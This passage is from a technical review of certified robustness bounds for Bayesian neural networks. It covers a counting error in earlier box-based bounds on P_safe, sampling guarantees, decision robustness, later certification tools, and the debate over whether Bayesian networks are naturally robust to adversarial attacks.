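Overlaps are common in large networks. In the 1x128 network, two boxes with a half-width of 4 standard deviations around independent samples overlap about 99.8% of the time. In the two-weight example, adding the masses without a correction would give 1.32, which is impossible for a probability.

The inclusion-exclusion calculation that Batten and colleagues describe gives the exact total. Each term is easy to compute because the overlap of several boxes is itself a box. For each weight, the shared interval runs from the highest lower end to the lowest upper end. But the number of terms can reach 1,023 for 10 boxes and more than a million for 20.

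Stopping early still gives a valid lower bound if the last step is a subtraction. For example, the sum of the masses minus the overlaps of all pairs never exceeds the true total. Wicker and colleagues used this Bonferroni bound in their 2023 preprint, but the formula printed there has its signs reversed.

The bound can be poor when boxes overlap heavily. Three boxes with a mass of 0.9 each and pairwise overlaps of 0.85 give a bound of 2.7 − 2.55 = 0.15, whereas counting only one of them would give 0.9.

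The counting affects both the newer and older results. Batten and colleagues state the inclusion–exclusion principle but do not report how many boxes they combined per image or whether they computed every term. PIE and GIE probably had fewer boxes to combine than fixed-box sampling, because they use more verifier calls on each sample.

### Which 2020 results are in doubt

The faulty calculation gives the right answer when only one box passes. Any 2020 bound that combines several boxes could be too high, and this affects all three sets of experiments.

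In the first experiment, Wicker and colleagues trained a network with 128 hidden neurons on noisy data from the curve y = x³ and bounded the probability that its output stayed within given limits. In the second, on aircraft collision avoidance, they reported bounds from 0.970 to 0.9999 for four safety properties. Each bound used between 2,000 and 10,500 samples, so the code may have merged a very large number of boxes.

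The third set used MNIST, where they made two specific claims:

- For 2x256, P_safe was above 0.9 for more than half of 100 test images. This is compatible with the corrected average of 72.0% for fixed-box sampling.
- For 2x512, the average bound was within 5% of an estimate from 500 sampled networks. The corrected average is only 22.0%, so a gap of at most five points would now require that estimate to be no higher than about 27%.

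The true probabilities may be as high as the 2020 paper reported, but the faulty calculation does not prove it. Batten and colleagues call the published values large overestimates, but they do not print the old and corrected values side by side, and they give no corrected results for the regression or collision-avoidance tests. The error does not affect the bound propagation or the measured running times, because the code checks each box before it computes the total.

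Wicker and colleagues do not appear to have published a correction. Their 2023 preprint came out before the report of the error and does not revise the 2020 figures. In the version published in 2024, they cite the paper by Batten and colleagues in their review of related work but do not mention the error there. Both the preprint and the published version link to a separate code release for their new experiments.

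## Other guarantees for Bayesian networks, and the work's reception

Batten and colleagues compared PIE and GIE only with fixed-box sampling. Among other guarantees for BNNs, some allow a small chance of error, and others concern the prediction averaged over the posterior instead of P_safe.

### Estimating P_safe by sampling

The simplest alternative to boxes is to draw many networks from the posterior, check each one and report the share that are robust. Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks*, worked out how many draws this takes. Each network is either robust or not, so a draw is like the toss of a biased coin. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, then gives a sufficient number of draws:

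n ≥ ln(2/γ) / (2θ²)

Here θ is the largest acceptable error and γ is the probability of exceeding it. Estimating P_safe to within 0.05 with 99% confidence takes 1,060 sampled networks, whatever their size, because the formula does not depend on the number of weights.

Reducing the error takes many more draws than raising the confidence. An error of 0.01 at 99% confidence requires 26,492 networks, while keeping the error at 0.05 with a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding it requires 2,902. Cardelli and colleagues reduce the number of draws by checking after each one whether the estimate is good enough to stop. With θ and γ both set to 0.075, they need at most 292 networks, and fewer than 200 when P_safe is close to 0 or 1.

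These numbers assume that a verifier can decide exactly whether each sampled network is robust, which is hard for large networks. For a network with 512 hidden neurons that distinguishes ones from sevens, Cardelli and colleagues had to limit the perturbation to a small patch of the image. For a convolutional network with about 4.3 million weights, they attacked each sampled network instead of verifying it. Their estimate is therefore the share of networks that survive the attack, which can be higher than P_safe. IBP underestimates P_safe because it fails to verify some robust networks. Running both the attack and IBP on the same samples would give upper and lower bounds on P_safe, apart from sampling error.

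A certified bound has no sampling error, and Wicker and colleagues argue that safety-critical uses may need this. The argument is weak when the bound is moderate. A certified bound of 60% leaves open whether the other 40% of draws are safe, which is a much larger uncertainty than a one-in-a-million chance that an estimate from sampling is bad.

Certification has a clearer advantage when P_safe is extremely close to 1. Showing by sampling, at 99% confidence, that fewer than one network in a million is unsafe would require drawing about 4.6 million networks and finding every one robust. In the MNIST network with 101,770 weights, a single box extending 7 standard deviations on each side of the mean holds all but about 0.00003% of the posterior mass, so verifying that one box would prove the claim.

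A verified box also identifies particular weights as safe, so the controllers of Lechner and colleagues can reject unsafe draws. Their guarantee holds for unlimited time, even though each output of a controller affects its next inputs. But as Wicker and colleagues explain, the guarantee covers a changed posterior that contains only the safe weights. The original posterior has no such guarantee, because a normal distribution always has some mass outside any box.

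Certified bounds loosen as networks grow, whereas the accuracy of a sampled estimate does not depend on the number of weights.

### Decision robustness

P_safe describes a single draw, but a BNN usually averages the class probabilities from many draws and picks the class with the highest average. Decision robustness means this choice stays correct for every input in the region. Two examples with two classes show that decision robustness can hold when P_safe is zero and fail when P_safe is high.

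- Take the earlier case in which half of all networks fail only at one input and the other half only at another, so that P_safe is 0. If a failing network gives the correct class a probability of 0.4 and the others give it 0.9, the average at both inputs is 0.65, and the averaged prediction is correct.
- Nine networks in ten give the correct class a probability of 0.52 everywhere. The tenth gives it 0.02 at one input. P_safe is 0.9, but the average at that input is 0.9 × 0.52 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.47, so the averaged prediction is wrong.

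A bound from PIE or GIE therefore does not show that the averaged prediction is safe, but it would with a suitable margin. For example, if at least 90% of networks give the correct class a probability of 0.6 or more throughout the region, the averaged probability is at least 0.54.

Wicker and colleagues extended their 2020 method to decision robustness in a 2023 preprint, which they published in revised form in 2024. They again place boxes around sampled weights, but the boxes no longer have to be safe. For each box, bound propagation gives the lowest probability m_i that any network in the box can assign to the correct class at any input in the region. With boxes J_i that do not overlap, the averaged probability is at least

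Σ_i P(J_i) · m_i

For the lower bound, the method assumes that weights outside the boxes give the correct class a probability of 0. For the upper bound, it uses the highest probability in each box and assumes a probability of 1 outside them. If the boxes hold 80% of the mass and the probabilities inside them lie between 0.7 and 0.95, the average is between 0.56 and 0.96. A lower bound above 0.5 guarantees that the correct class is chosen.

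Large boxes matter here too, because uncovered mass weakens both bounds. PIE's stopping rule would not carry over directly, because enlarging a box covers more mass but also lowers m_i. A new rule would have to find the best compromise between the two.

### Upper bounds on P_safe

A low certified bound can mean either that few networks are robust or that the method failed to verify many robust ones. Wicker and colleagues added upper bounds on P_safe, which help to tell these cases apart. They look for boxes in which every network is unsafe and subtract the probability mass of those boxes from 1 to get the upper bound. An attack can help find these boxes, because a single input that every network in a box gets wrong is enough to show that they are all unsafe.

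For example, the two-weight network from the earlier sections has an output of at least 1.21, which is unsafe, whenever both weights are between 1.1 and 3.1. This box has a mass of 0.018, so P_safe is at most 0.982. The best single safe box gives a lower bound of 0.708, and the true value is about 0.948. Batten and colleagues give only lower bounds, but PIE could in principle expand unsafe boxes in the same way.

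In the preprint, Wicker and colleagues applied both bounds to 40 small BNNs for aircraft collision avoidance. They divided the possible situations into 1.8 million regions and called a region safe if P_safe was certainly above 0.98 and unsafe if it was certainly below 0.05. They report that 74% of the regions were safe, about 20% were unsafe and 6% were undecided. The computation took 61 hours.

These results are hard to reconcile with the stated settings of five samples per region and boxes of 2.5 standard deviations. Wicker and colleagues say these networks have about 5,000 parameters. At that size, a box of the stated width holds less than 10⁻²⁶ of a normal posterior with independent weights, so five such boxes cannot give a bound of 0.98. Either the boxes were wider than stated or the code calculated their mass in some other way. The preprint's settings for MNIST and traffic signs raise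 the same problem with much larger networks.

The problem does not affect networks trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which represents the posterior by a finite set of sampled networks. The method can verify each sampled network separately and add up the probabilities of those that pass, without using boxes. This makes certification much easier, but the guarantee covers only the sampled networks.

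The published version reports different experiments. For chest X-rays, Wicker and colleagues obtained useful bounds on the averaged prediction at 128 × 128 pixels but not at 224 × 224. They also used upper bounds to certify that the BNN stays uncertain about images that are not X-rays, such as a picture of a shoe. If no class can reach an average probability of 0.8 anywhere in the region, an attacker cannot make the BNN confident by changing the image within that region.

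### Bounding the average without boxes of weights

*BNN-DP* (2023), by Adams, Patane and colleagues, bounds the averaged prediction by dynamic programming, which solves a problem backwards one stage at a time. The method uses the fact that a layer's activations take far fewer numbers to describe than its weights. A layer that connects 512 neurons to another 512, for example, has more than 260,000 weights.

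Let V_k(z) be the expected final output when layer k has activations z. At the last layer, V is simply the output. For each earlier layer,

V_k(z) = E[ V_{k+1}(z′) ]

where z′ stands for the random activations of the next layer. The expectation is over the weights between the two layers only. If those weights are independent and normal, the weighted sums entering the next layer are normal too, with means and variances that depend on z. The functions V soon become too complicated to compute exactly, so the method replaces them with simpler bounds.

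Wicker and colleagues say this approach is more precise than bounds based on boxes of weights, but it applies only to decision robustness. P_safe depends on whether the same network is safe at every input, and averaging layer by layer does not keep individual networks separate.

Wicker and colleagues also discuss a 2021 framework by Berrada and colleagues, *Make Sure You're Unsure*, which certifies some forms of decision robustness. It mainly uses the functional Lagrangian, which replaces the constant multipliers of ordinary Lagrangian duality with functions. The framework requires each weight to have a limited range, so the tails of a normal posterior must first be cut off. In a large network, almost every draw from the original posterior has at least one weight outside the range, even with a cut-off at 3 standard deviations, so a guarantee for the clipped posterior does not carry over to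 the original.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-Averse Certification of Bayesian Neural Networks*, return to sampling. They compare their tool, RAC-BNN, with BNN-DP on the average of a score that runs from −1 for a confident correct answer to 1 for a confident wrong one. On MNIST, the upper and lower bounds from BNN-DP were 1.572 apart, more than three quarters of the score's full range. RAC-BNN reduced the gap to 0.1 and took about 4 seconds instead of 25.

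This comparison favours RAC-BNN because RAC-BNN solves an easier problem. It samples the inputs as well as the weights, so its guarantee covers typical perturbations and can miss a rare harmful one, while BNN-DP covers every input in the region. The user of RAC-BNN also chooses the gap in advance, which determines how many samples the tool draws.

RAC-BNN is more informative about bad outcomes because it can estimate the average score over only the worst half or quarter of the samples. For clothing images with random pixel noise, the average over all samples was −0.191, so the network was right on average. The average was 0.443 over the worst half and 0.885 over the worst quarter.

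### How later papers treat the work

Wicker and colleagues cite Batten and colleagues but mistakenly describe the approach as based on MILP, when it uses bound propagation. They correctly note that the work addresses only P_safe, and they do not test PIE or GIE. Zhang and colleagues do not cite the work, although they review several other certification methods for BNNs.

*Certified Uncertainty Propagation in One-Shot Federated Bayesian Models via Posterior Event Transport* (Mohammadi, Badiei and colleagues, 2026) cites the work for "tighter region-based bounds". The paper studies federated learning, in which several clients train networks on their own data and a server combines the networks without seeing the data. In the paper's setting, each client trains a BNN, and the server averages one set of weights from each.

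The average of two safe networks can be unsafe, so certifying each client's network is not enough. In the two-weight network, the weights (4, 0.2) and (0.2, 4) both give a safe output of 0.8, but their average, (2.1, 2.1), gives 4.41. Mohammadi and colleagues therefore take one box from each client, average the boxes and verify the result with IBP. If the averaged box passes, they multiply the masses of the clients' boxes and add the product to the bound. They keep only boxes that do not overlap, which avoids the counting problems of the earlier work.

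They tested the method on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images, with two, three or five clients and ε = 0.001. The average bounds ranged from 22.5% to 46.9%, depending on the dataset and network. Placing boxes directly in the distribution of the averaged weights gave much higher bounds, from 72.6% to 91.2%. They fixed every posterior standard deviation at 0.00001 after training, so the sampled networks were nearly identical, and the results show little about BNNs with more uncertain weights.

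Mohammadi and colleagues did not use PIE or GIE. They tried boxes with half-widths of 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 standard deviations, and one of their results suggests that expansion would have helped. For some MNIST tests of the network with 128 hidden neurons, every sampled network passed IBP, but the direct bound was always 92.74%. This is almost exactly the average mass of a single box with a half-width of 7 standard deviations around a sample. At that width nearly all boxes overlap, so the method could keep only one. A half-width of 8 standard deviations would raise the mass to about 99.8%, and PIE would have gone on to test a box of that size.

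### The dispute over natural robustness

Some researchers became interested in BNNs because they expected averaging over many networks to protect against attacks. Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues prove a version of this under idealised conditions in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (2025).

Many attacks use the gradient of the loss to change an input so that the prediction gets worse. If a network fits all realistic data perfectly, the loss is zero everywhere on the surface where those data lie, so any remaining gradient must point away from the surface. Bortolussi and colleagues show that for every such network of infinite width, another network fits the data equally well but has the opposite gradient. Averaging over the posterior cancels these gradients, which leaves the attack no direction to follow.

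The proof requires infinitely wide networks, data that lie on a flat subspace and an average over the true posterior. Bortolussi and colleagues expect some protection to remain when these conditions hold only approximately. In their experiments on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, BNNs resisted attacks, including some that do not use gradients, better than ordinary networks did.

Even under ideal conditions, this result does not imply a high P_safe, because the gradients cancel only in the average and each sampled network may still be easy to attack. It also does not certify the averaged prediction, because a zero gradient at an image does not rule out a harmful change a short distance away.

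In *Attacking Bayes* (2024), Feng, Rudner and colleagues reject the broader claim that BNNs are naturally robust. They report that fairly simple attacks succeed against BNNs, including networks trained with HMC, and they attribute some of the earlier evidence for this robustness to experimental errors.

The MNIST networks that Batten and colleagues attacked were not naturally robust either, but their posteriors were approximate and mostly very narrow, so the attacks do not test the theorem. The approximation can greatly affect estimated robustness. Cardelli and colleagues trained the same kind of network in three ways. Under HMC, the estimated robustness changed smoothly with the size of the perturbation, but under Monte Carlo dropout, an approximation that takes less computation, it jumped from 1 to 0, as it would for a network with fixed weights.

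Training for robustness strongly affects what verifiers can certify. With ordinary training, Wicker and colleagues certified P_safe above 0.7 for MNIST networks with one hidden layer at ε = 0.001, but the bounds were poor for deeper networks. They then trained networks with a likelihood that accounts for worst-case perturbations. At ε = 0.03, which is 30 times larger, the bounds for these networks began to fall only with three wide layers.
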